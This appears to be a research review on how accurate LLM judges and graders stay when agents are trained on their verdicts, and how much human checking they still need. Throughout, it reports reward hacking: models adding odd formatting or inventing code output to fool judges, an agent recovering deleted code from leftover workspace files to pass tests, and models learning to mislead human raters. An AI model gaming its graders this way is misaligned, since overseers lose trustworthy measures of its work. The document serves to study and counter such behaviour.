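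## Does a grader stay accurate when agents are trained on its verdicts?

A judge usually becomes less accurate if its mistakes follow a pattern and training goes on for long enough. The accuracy figures for judges so far come from runs by agents that hadn't yet been trained on that judge's verdicts. Even without such training, a judge can do worse on new cases, as Wahi's judge did outside the 15 directories used to tune it. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it rewards agents for whatever the judge overrates.

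Suppose a judge grades the salary tasks correctly, except that it passes any wrong total that comes with a long, confident account of how the agent checked it. At first, 2% of the wrong runs contain such an account, so the judge's false positive rate is 2%. But wrong runs with such an account earn the same reward as correct runs, and an agent that is bad at arithmetic can produce them more easily. If training raises their share to 80% of the wrong runs, the false positive rate rises to 80%, even though the judge's model and instructions haven't changed.

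### Random errors and errors an agent can repeat

Random errors do much less harm. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a good run and 0 for a bad one, and let $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ be the judge's false positive and false negative rates. If its errors depend on nothing else about the run, the average reward is

$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*.$$

If a grader passes 20% of bad runs and fails 10% of good ones, good runs receive an average reward of 0.9 and bad runs 0.2. The difference is 0.7, compared with 1 under a perfect grader, so training still favours good runs but the agent learns more slowly.

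*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. One of these studies, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), reversed the results of programming tests at random during training. Reversing them for whole groups of attempts up to 15% of the time left the model's best score within two points of normal, but reversing 10% of individual results lowered the score by 3 to 4.7 points.

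In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the right answer, and built faults into the grader. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. So did a fault that rejected correct answers in a common format, because the models learned to use a different format.

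Accepting wrong answers did more damage when the model could learn to trigger the error. In one set of experiments reported by Gupta and Joshi, the grader passed any answer that contained a certain word. When that was a polite opening word, the model mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy levelled off too early and ended at 64.3%. When it was a word associated with computer code, the model started writing code that it couldn't run and inventing the output, and its final accuracy was 0.6%. With a correct grader, final accuracy was 85.6%.

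Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a feature $t$, such as a word, let $S_t$ be the answers that contain it, and let $A^*(y)$ measure how much better answer $y$ is than the model's other attempts at the same problem, according to a correct grader. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

Rewarding a feature with a negative $C(t)$ makes the model worse if the feature is common at the start. If the feature is rare, it tends to disappear before the model learns to exploit it.

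The result of training is hard to predict from the grader's error rate. One faulty grader accepted wrong answers within a certain margin on either side of the correct number, and another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided grader made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it trained the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

### How far training can go before quality falls

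In 2022, developers mostly trained chatbots with a *reward model*, a model that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as training against such a model continues. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then trained a language model on a smaller model's scores and used the large model's scores as the true reward.

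They found that the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{init}}$. A larger $\alpha$ means faster early improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means that the reward model's errors catch up sooner. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance, the whole improvement is gone. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the true reward changes like this:

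| KL divergence from the start | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

The smaller reward model's score keeps rising the whole time, so a developer who watches only that score will see steady progress.

Gao and colleagues attribute the pattern to two effects, the first of which is noise. If a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both vary equally, only half of any increase in the score is real. Noise makes the score too optimistic, but under simple assumptions it would never cause the true reward to fall. They think the true reward falls mainly because of the second effect, which is that the model starts producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in that data, but answers can grow past the length where this holds.

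Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward peaked higher. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fits about as well.

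Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the largest possible improvement grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The rule also implies that the safe limit on $K$ grows with $\log M$, so doubling the number of comparisons raises that limit by only about 0.7. The formula fitted the experiments well, but a 70-billion-parameter model was again used in place of people. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one.

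These formulas come from single answers to prompts, and nobody has measured their constants for a judge that grades long agent runs. The same rise and fall also occurs with LLM judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained on judges that didn't reason before scoring got higher and higher scores from those judges, but eventually did worse with a stronger "gold-standard" judge. Models trained on judges that reasoned first got very high scores from the gold-standard judge, but according to Gupta and Joshi, their answers had fooled that judge as well.

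### A small judge on school mathematics

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They replaced the program that normally checks the answers with a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The judge read the problem, the correct answer and the trained model's work, then gave a score from 1 to 5.

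When they trained the smaller of two models without any restraint, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. The model had learned to add odd formatting that misled the judge. They then tried two restraints. A KL penalty keeps the model close to where it started. *Gradient regularization* instead discourages solutions where a small change in the model would change the score a lot. With $\tilde{R}$ for the judge's score, $J$ for its average and $\phi$ for the model's parameters, training maximises

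$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R}] - \gamma \,\lVert \nabla_\phi J \rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the restraint. The idea is that answers that fool a judge often depend on narrow quirks, while a good answer still gets a high score when its wording changes slightly. Accuracy on the test problems was:

| Reward and restraint | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
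| Judge, no restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program, no restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Program, gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularization, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Gradient regularization prevented this, but accuracy was still 8 to 15 points lower than when the program did the grading with the same regularization. The judge was very weak by current standards, so a better one would probably have stayed accurate for longer. But this judge was given the correct answer, which a judge of open-ended agent work wouldn't have.

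The gradient grew as the model began to exploit the judge, which could give developers an early warning. Ackermann and colleagues caution that the method might fail if a judge is wrong about a broad range of similar answers, because small changes wouldn't affect the score there either.

### Do better judges train better agents?

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents Mobile-JudgeBench, a set of 931 runs by agents using Android phones. Two to four people labelled each run as a success or a failure. Across 30 combinations of judging method and model, the judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

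Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on easy phone tasks, using a different source of reward each time. They tested each version with the benchmark's own rule-based check:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy against human labels | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all tasks | Final success rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
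| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate graders trained better agents. The first row has an unfair advantage because the same check provided the reward and measured the result, but the agent trained on GPT-5-mini's verdicts still beat those trained on the two less accurate judges. GPT-5.2 and Qwen had the same accuracy, but GPT-5.2's precision was 93.7% and Qwen's only 80.2%. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts had a slightly higher peak score, which would make sense if passing failed runs does more harm than failing successful ones, but by the end of training the two agents were level on the full set of tasks.

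The experiment covers one environment and one judging method, apparently with a single training run for each reward. It also doesn't show whether the judges stayed accurate, because the accuracy figures come from the benchmark's stored runs, which other agents produced. Grading a sample of the trained agents' runs by hand would have answered that.

On open-ended questions, the most accurate judge isn't always the best one to train on. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that gave true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with judges that gave scores from 0 to 10. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, scoring made it less accurate in all four settings, yet training on the scores gave better results in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because the training method learns from differences between attempts at the same question. If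 eight attempts all get the same verdict, there is nothing to learn from, while finer scores can still rank them. The differences were small, though, and another model graded the results.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring a judge's accuracy during training, by checking its verdicts against a panel of three stronger models as training went on. Gupta and Joshi report that, with a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share did not grow. But when the panel models compared whole answers without the list of criteria, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the criteria well, but the criteria left out things that mattered.

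Developers can also look for a judge's weaknesses before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) proposes screening judges for the flaws that a model would exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how they affect training. Gupta and Joshi describe one such experiment, in which models learned to exploit six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps. Because some biases took hundreds of steps to be exploited, a short trial could make a judge look safer than it is.

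### Tests and human raters have the same problem

Agents also exploit fixed tests. To create training tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from working programs and had the agent rebuild them, with the program's existing tests as the reward. As the agent improved, it sometimes reconstructed the missing information from files left in its workspace. The rebuilt feature could work and pass the tests, but the agent was practicing recovering deleted code instead of learning to write it. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring tools, which suggests that even when tests determine the reward, a person or a tool needs to check how the agent passed them.

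Fixed tests are easier to repair than LLM judges. A developer can remove the leftover files and confirm that agents can no longer exploit them, but it is harder to be sure that a new instruction has stopped an LLM judge from favoring confident explanations. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of scripts that grade tool-using agents, in which 13 leading models exploited flaws in up to 22.3% of cases. Repairing the environments cut the average exploitation rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success rate.

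Human graders can be misled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after training for human approval. Raters had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. They accepted incorrect answers from the trained models more often, by 24.1% on questions about stories and 18.3% on programming tasks, although the models hadn't become better at the tasks. False acceptances rose much less when the models were trained on actual correctness instead.

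A re-examination casts doubt on the size of this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut the stories so short that the model being trained couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could only reward arguments that sounded convincing, and the model being trained could learn little besides how to produce them.

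Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model but kept the stories short, although the model learned very little. They didn't repeat the tests with human raters, and they still accept that training for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. But their result suggests that the incentive is much weaker when the grader has the evidence it needs and the model can earn the reward honestly.

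### Why a mistake filter is less exposed

A mistake filter in *Memento No More* only selects where a hint goes and doesn't score runs, so training doesn't reward the agent for evading it. The filter can still become less accurate, because training removes the mistakes it finds and leaves the ones it misses. Suppose agents forget to remove duplicate institutions in 100 states, and the code has a recognisable form in 80 of them. A filter that looks for that form has a recall of 80%. If training cuts those 80 cases to 5 and doesn't affect the other 20, the filter finds 5 of 25, a recall of 20%. Its count has fallen by 94%, but the mistake has become only 75% less common, so a developer who measured progress by the filter's count would overestimate it.

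The protection also disappears if the developer starts using the filter's output as a score, for example by penalising runs it flags. The agent would then get the same reward for rewriting the code in a form the filter doesn't detect as for removing the duplicates.

Cheating can also enter through the training examples. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from example runs, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them began to cheat within the first 100 steps of the reinforcement learning that followed. A filter built for duplicated institutions would not have caught any of those examples. Composer 2.5 combined hints with reinforcement learning, so its hints did not protect against the workarounds that the test-based reward encouraged.

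### Fresh human grading during training

The best way to check whether a particular judge stays accurate is to have people grade new runs at intervals while the agent trains. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a grader's false positive and false negative rates on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They found no training studies of graders for long agent tasks, and although Mobile-JudgeBench comes close, it didn't report these rates. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, also lists the robustness of judges under sustained training as an open problem.

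A developer could save the agent at five points during training and have people grade 150 runs from each, without seeing the judge's verdicts. At ten minutes per run, the grading would take 125 hours. The graders would need access to the files, mailboxes or databases that the agent changed. An agent that has learned to write convincing reports could also mislead a person who reads only the report.

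Precision alone could fail to show that a judge has become less accurate during training. Suppose the agent's true success rate rises from 30% to 60%, while the judge's false positive rate rises from 10% to 30% and its recall stays at 90%. The judge's precision rises from 79% to 82%, even though it now passes three times as large a share of the failed runs. People therefore have to grade enough failed runs to estimate the false positive rate separately.

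The same test should include an agent trained on a fixed check and, on a smaller scale, one trained on human verdicts. Both should start from the same model as the agent trained on the judge's verdicts and train for the same length of time. If the judge's false positive rate rose much faster than the other two graders' rates, the judge would be the weak point. If all three rates rose together, the tasks would probably be too easy to cheat on.

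Collecting new human feedback during training can also correct it. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of collecting this feedback and building a new reward model at $k$ evenly spaced points. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same and the distances simply added up, the true reward would be $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single reward model. In the earlier example, four such stages would raise it at $d = 8$ from 1.35 to 5.78. This is probably optimistic, because later reward models may have to judge answers that are harder to tell apart.

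Egashira and colleagues tested a different schedule, replacing the faulty grader with a correct one at regular steps. Using the correct grader once every ten steps was mostly enough where training had levelled off too early. Where accuracy had collapsed, it was needed every second step, which would be far too often for people to do the grading. Even then, the models usually kept the feature that fooled the faulty grader and combined it with correct answers. Accuracy recovered, but the faulty grader still passed nearly everything.

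## How much human checking does an automated reviewer still need?

When people measure how often an agent succeeds, using an LLM judge usually cuts the number of runs they have to label by less than half. A judge can save much more reading when they are looking for mistakes. But developers can only learn which mistakes it misses if people read some of the runs it passed, preferably before seeing its verdict.

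### Correcting the judged success rate

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs and a judge passes 70% of them. People then read another 300 runs chosen at random, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each, and the judge grades the same 300:

| | People say it succeeded | People say it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 180 | 30 |
| Judge fails it | 20 | 70 |

The judge passed 180 of the 200 good runs, so its *sensitivity* (recall on good runs) is 0.9. It failed 70 of the 100 bad runs, so its *specificity* is 0.7, equivalent to a false positive rate of 30%.

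Let $b$ be the agent's true success rate, $p$ the rate at which the judge passes runs, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The passes consist of good runs that the judge recognised and bad runs that it let through:

$$p = q_1 b + (1 - q_0)(1 - b) = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,b + 1 - q_0.$$

Solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.70 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.667.$$

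Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The correction comes from a 1978 method for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is.

Without the correction, this judge would score an agent that failed every run at 30% and a perfect agent at 90%. It overrates agents with a true success rate below 75% and underrates better ones. It also understates improvements. If the judged rate rises from 70% to 73%, the true rate has risen by five points.

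### Why the corrected estimate is less certain

The values 0.9 and 0.7 come from only 300 runs, so they could easily be a few points off. With $n$ judged runs, and $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad runs in the human sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + b^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-b)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}.$$

The first term is the sampling error in the judged rate, and the other two come from uncertainty about the judge's own errors. Dividing by $0.6^2$ makes all three larger. In the example, the 95% interval is 66.7% plus or minus 7.0 points. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margin would be 1.5 points. Having the judge grade a million runs instead of 10,000 would only reduce the margin from 7.0 to 6.8 points, because the human-checked sample would be no larger.

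The 300 human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate. People found 200 successes in 300 runs, which gives the same 66.7% with an interval of plus or minus 5.3 points. The correction formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's errors, not to estimate the agent's success rate directly.

Lee and colleagues work out when the formula beats human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%. Even at 90%, the formula only helps when the agent's true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

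### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* reaches the same corrected rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. It starts with the judge's average over the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge on the small one. With $y_j$ for the human verdict on run $j$ and $\hat{y}_j$ for the judge's, both 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the estimate is

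$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - \hat{y}_j),$$

where $N$ is now the number of runs that only the judge graded and $n$ the number that people labelled too. In the example, the judge passed 210 of the 300 runs and people passed 200, so the second term is $-10/300$, and the estimate is 70% minus 3.3 points.

A tuned version averages this estimate with the plain human one and gives more weight to the judge when its verdicts follow the human ones closely. With the best weight, it is never less precise than the human labels alone. For the example, the formulas give:

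| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 judge verdicts, uncorrected | 70.0% | ±0.9 points |
| 300 human labels alone | 66.7% | ±5.3 points |
| Correction formula | 66.7% | ±7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 66.7% | ±4.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 66.7% | ±4.2 points |

The uncorrected estimate has by far the narrowest interval, but the true rate is outside it. In the last row, the 300 human labels plus the judge are as informative as about 476 human labels alone, which saves roughly 29 hours of reading.

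*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large samples the correction formula is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. The paper also compares the methods on votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using human labels for a random tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the correction formula, too wide to be useful, and 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method. But the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone give an interval roughly 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. The judges, which were only a little better than guessing, don't seem to have saved any human work.

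The correction formula has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the agent changes after people have labelled the sample. Suppose the agent improves from 67% to 90% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judged rate rises to 84%, and the correction formula gives $(0.84 - 0.3)/0.6 = 90\%$. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels still subtracts 3.3 points and gives 80.7%. Lee and colleagues show this advantage more generally. Neither method is safe with old labels if the agent trains on the judge's verdicts, because the judge's error rates can then change too.

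### At most a factor of two

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what any such correction can save. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For any unbiased method, $n$ human labels are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2}$$

labels without a judge, however many runs the judge grades. They then show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the agent succeeds. A judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can therefore reduce the number of human labels by half at best.

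To see why, take 1,000 runs, of which 900 succeeded, and a judge that is right on 900 and wrong on 100. There are as many errors as failures. If the judge catches 60 of the 100 failures, the 40 it missed account for 40 of its errors, and the other 60 must be false alarms. Whatever number it catches, half of the runs it flags are good ones. The best case is that it catches all 100 failures and also flags 100 good runs. Then

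$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{2b} = 1 - \frac{1}{1.8} \approx 0.44,$$

and each human label counts for 1.8. As $b$ approaches 1, $\rho^2$ approaches one half but never gets there.

Dorner and colleagues mostly measured smaller savings. They used strong models of the time as judges on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and on the chat questions of MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the judge multiplied the effective number of human labels by less than two, except when the best models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MMLU the factor was often well below two. Letting the judge give a probability helped a little. Earlier studies of similar methods rarely found a factor above 1.5.

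A judge can be more accurate than the agent and still reduce human checking only a little. In the example, the judge is right on 83% of runs and the agent succeeds on 67%, so the theorem that limits the reduction to a factor of two doesn't apply. The judge is wrong half as often as the agent fails, so a more general version of the theorem allows a factor of up to four, but the actual factor is 1.6.

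A high rate of agreement isn't enough for ranking agents either. If a judge agrees with people 90% of the time, its score for an agent can be up to ten points too high or too low, so without further assumptions a developer can only be sure which of two agents is better if their scores differ by more than 20 points. Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which the ranking is reversed. The models answer yes-or-no questions, the judge's answers serve as the answer key, and every model is right wherever the judge is. A better model's additional correct answers are all on questions the judge got wrong, so they are marked wrong and the better model scores lower.

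The theorem applies to estimating a score, not to finding mistakes. In the example with 1,000 runs, the best possible judge flags 200, including all 100 failures. It saves less than half the labels needed to estimate the success rate, but a person looking for failures has to read only the 200 flagged runs, which takes 33 hours instead of 167. Someone would still need to read some of the other 800 to check whether the judge had missed any failures.

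The limit also matters less when grading is much easier than doing the task. A judge that has the reference answer, or can open Rena's mailbox and look for the right total, may make far fewer mistakes than the agent. But a fixed outcome check can often grade tasks with reference answers without a judge.

### Approving an agent with an imperfect judge

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether an agent is good enough to release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. It limits the chance of approving a bad agent to about the level the developer chooses, such as 5%, even though the judge makes mistakes.

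Suppose an agent must fail less than 25% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of bad runs and 20% of good ones. If the agent failed exactly 25% of the time, the judge would flag $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 37.5\%$ of its runs. To pass, an agent's flagged share must be below 37.5% by a margin that allows for chance and for uncertainty about the judge. With 10,000 judged runs and 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, the flagged share must be below about 31%, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate of 16%. With the 100 human labels alone, an agent could pass with an observed failure rate of up to about 18%, so this judge makes it harder for a good agent to pass. With a judge that flagged 95% of bad runs and 5% of good ones, an agent could pass with an estimated failure rate of up to about 21%.

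In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful chatbot answers, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually approved good models more often than Feng and colleagues' test did. The advantage of their test is that it shows the developer which of the judge's errors are causing the problem. They warn against using the test's human labels to choose the judge as well, because a judge that looks best on 100 labels may have done well by chance.

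With so few labels, it can help to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using the human labels to set limits on the judge's error rates. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping cases by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest, but the estimates may be biased if the limits are wrong.

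### What to read in 50 hours

The judge in the example passes 7,000 of the 10,000 runs, about 1,000 of them wrongly. It also fails about 670 good runs. A developer with 50 hours for human review, enough to read 300 runs in full, can look for these errors in several ways.

Random reading would find about 50 of them, including 30 bad runs that the judge passed. It is the only one of these approaches that fairly estimates the judge's error rates without further adjustment, but it is slow to find rare mistakes, as are random samples of passing runs.

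People find errors faster when they read more of the verdicts that are likely to be wrong. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang and colleagues had a person check 872 verdicts from the model that grades proposed repairs, of which 713 were passes and 159 were fails. The person overturned 30 of the passes (4%) and 43 of the fails (27%). Someone who read only the fails would have found 59% of the errors in 18% of the reading. For training, though, the wrongly passed repairs may matter more, and finding those would have meant reading the passes too. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing which cases people should label. These methods improved the precision of the measured agreement between judge and people by up to 41% compared with random choice.

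A judge's confidence can also determine what people read. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, accept a verdict only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold, which they set as follows:

1. People label a calibration set, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each case.
2. Starting from a very high threshold, software counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it, and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
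3. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops before that upper limit exceeds the rate the user allows.

Asking a model how sure it is doesn't work well. Even GPT-4 greatly overestimated how often people would agree with it. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge several times, each time with a few labelled examples from a different human annotator, and estimate its confidence from how often its answers agree. This halved GPT-4's calibration error.

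One study set a target of 90% agreement with people on summaries of online posts and used 500 human labels for calibration. Its method starts with a cheap model, passes doubtful cases to stronger ones and leaves the rest undecided. The method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, but it accepted verdicts on only 55.7% of the summaries. GPT-4 met the target in 42% of the splits with a naive confidence threshold of 0.9, and in none without a threshold.

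If a judge of agent runs left the same share undecided and people reviewed those cases, they would have to read about 4,400 of the 10,000 runs, which would take more than 700 hours. At 90% agreement, up to 560 of the other 5,600 verdicts could be wrong, and nobody would read those runs because the judge was confident. Some of the 50 hours should therefore go to checking a random sample of confident verdicts. Dorner and colleagues add that a score based only on confident verdicts can be biased if the judge is unsure about failures more often than successes.

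### Letting a model point to the mistake

A developer can use a model to make each run quicker to read, instead of choosing which runs people read. To label the failed web searches for *SearchAuditor*, Liang and colleagues first gave Claude Opus 4.6 each run, along with the question, the agent's answer and the correct answer. The model proposed a few places where the run might have gone wrong, each with a short reason and an error type. A person then checked each proposal against the run and could move it to an earlier step, change the error type or reject it.

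The annotators also made decisions that the model's proposals didn't cover. They kept 1,243 of the 1,674 runs that an automatic grader had marked as wrong. They removed runs with acceptable answers, such as another name for the same thing, and runs with ambiguous questions, damaged records or no single decisive mistake.

Human checking still matters because models often pick the wrong step. With GPT-5.5, *SearchAuditor* found the exact step in 44.9% of runs and an acceptable one in 58.7%. A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. Another agent, Kimi-K2.6, got 9.4% of failed searches right when it restarted them from scratch, but only 4.2% when it continued from the step that a plain GPT-5.5 prompt had blamed, with that prompt's advice. With *SearchAuditor*'s diagnoses, it got 17.4% right.

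Only one person labelled each run, after seeing the model's proposals, so we can't tell how often the proposals influenced the labels. Liang and colleagues didn't test the model that made the proposals, which avoided one obvious problem. They did test a newer version from the same family, Claude Opus 4.8, which did worse than GPT-5.5, so the labels don't visibly favour it.

### Anchoring and blind labelling

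People's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that students who saw a model's suggested labels were more accurate and agreed with each other more. They also corrected many wrong suggestions, but the paper warns that annotators may accept more of a model's errors as they come to trust it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a language model's suggestions influenced crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task. It is unclear whether experts would be less susceptible. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators liked how quickly they could work from a model's labels but found some of the labels too broad.

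Anchoring is a serious problem when people check a judge, because it hides the errors the check is meant to measure. Suppose the people who read the 300 runs see the judge's verdicts first and accept half of its 50 mistakes. Measured agreement rises from 83% to 92%, and the judge's false positive rate appears to be 16% instead of 30%. The estimated success rate is still reasonable, rising only from 66.7% to 68.3%, because false positives and false negatives partly cancel out, but the developer would think the judge is much more accurate than it is.

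A person who starts from the judge's findings may also miss what the judge missed. In 141 of Badave and colleagues' industrial runs, both the judge and the human reviewer found a hallucination. Reviewers identified faulty reasoning in 19 of these runs, but the judge flagged it in only 4 of those 19. Reviewers found references to nonexistent things in 13 runs, of which the judge flagged 3. Reviewers who had only confirmed or rejected the judge's findings could have missed most of these errors.

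The remedy is *blind labelling*, in which people record their own verdict before they see the model's. The person who checked the repair grader for Liang and colleagues did this, finalising their answers before comparing them with the grader's. Reviewers can still use the model's help afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from what they write, showed annotators the model's answer after their first judgement, which revealed some cases they had overlooked. One was the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", a clue that the speaker is vegetarian. If reviewers keep both their first and revised answers, the developer can see what the model contributed and how often it changed the reviewers' minds.

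Blind labelling loses the time saved by pre-screening, because the reviewer has to find the mistake unaided. A reasonable compromise is to choose perhaps 100 of the 300 runs at random to read blind, and to read the rest with the model's suggestions. If reviewers find the judge's errors noticeably more often in the blind runs than in the assisted ones, the suggestions are probably making them miss errors.

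### Measuring hours and missed errors together

The statistical papers count human labels rather than hours, and they measure the error in a score. Developers who want to find mistakes need to know how many remain after a given number of hours of human review, and different methods could do best on these two measures. Tuned prediction-powered inference gives the most precise estimate of the success rate in the example, but it doesn't identify any faulty runs beyond those that people read.

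An experiment could compare the methods. Three people would read each of 1,000 runs blind and settle their disagreements. This would take at least 500 hours. Other reviewers would then get 50 hours each to check a judge's verdicts on the same runs. Some would check verdicts at random, others would check those with the lowest confidence, and others would use a model's suggestions. Several reviewers would have to try each method, because people differ in speed and care. The results should include the hours spent on calibration labels and list serious missed errors separately from trivial ones.

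With the error rates in the example, the judge would wrongly pass about 100 of the 1,000 runs. A reviewer who read 300 runs at random would miss at least 70 of those errors on average. If a model's suggestions cut review time to three minutes per run, the reviewer could read all 1,000 in the same 50 hours. This would catch more errors as long as the reviewer missed fewer than 70 through haste or anchoring on the suggestions.
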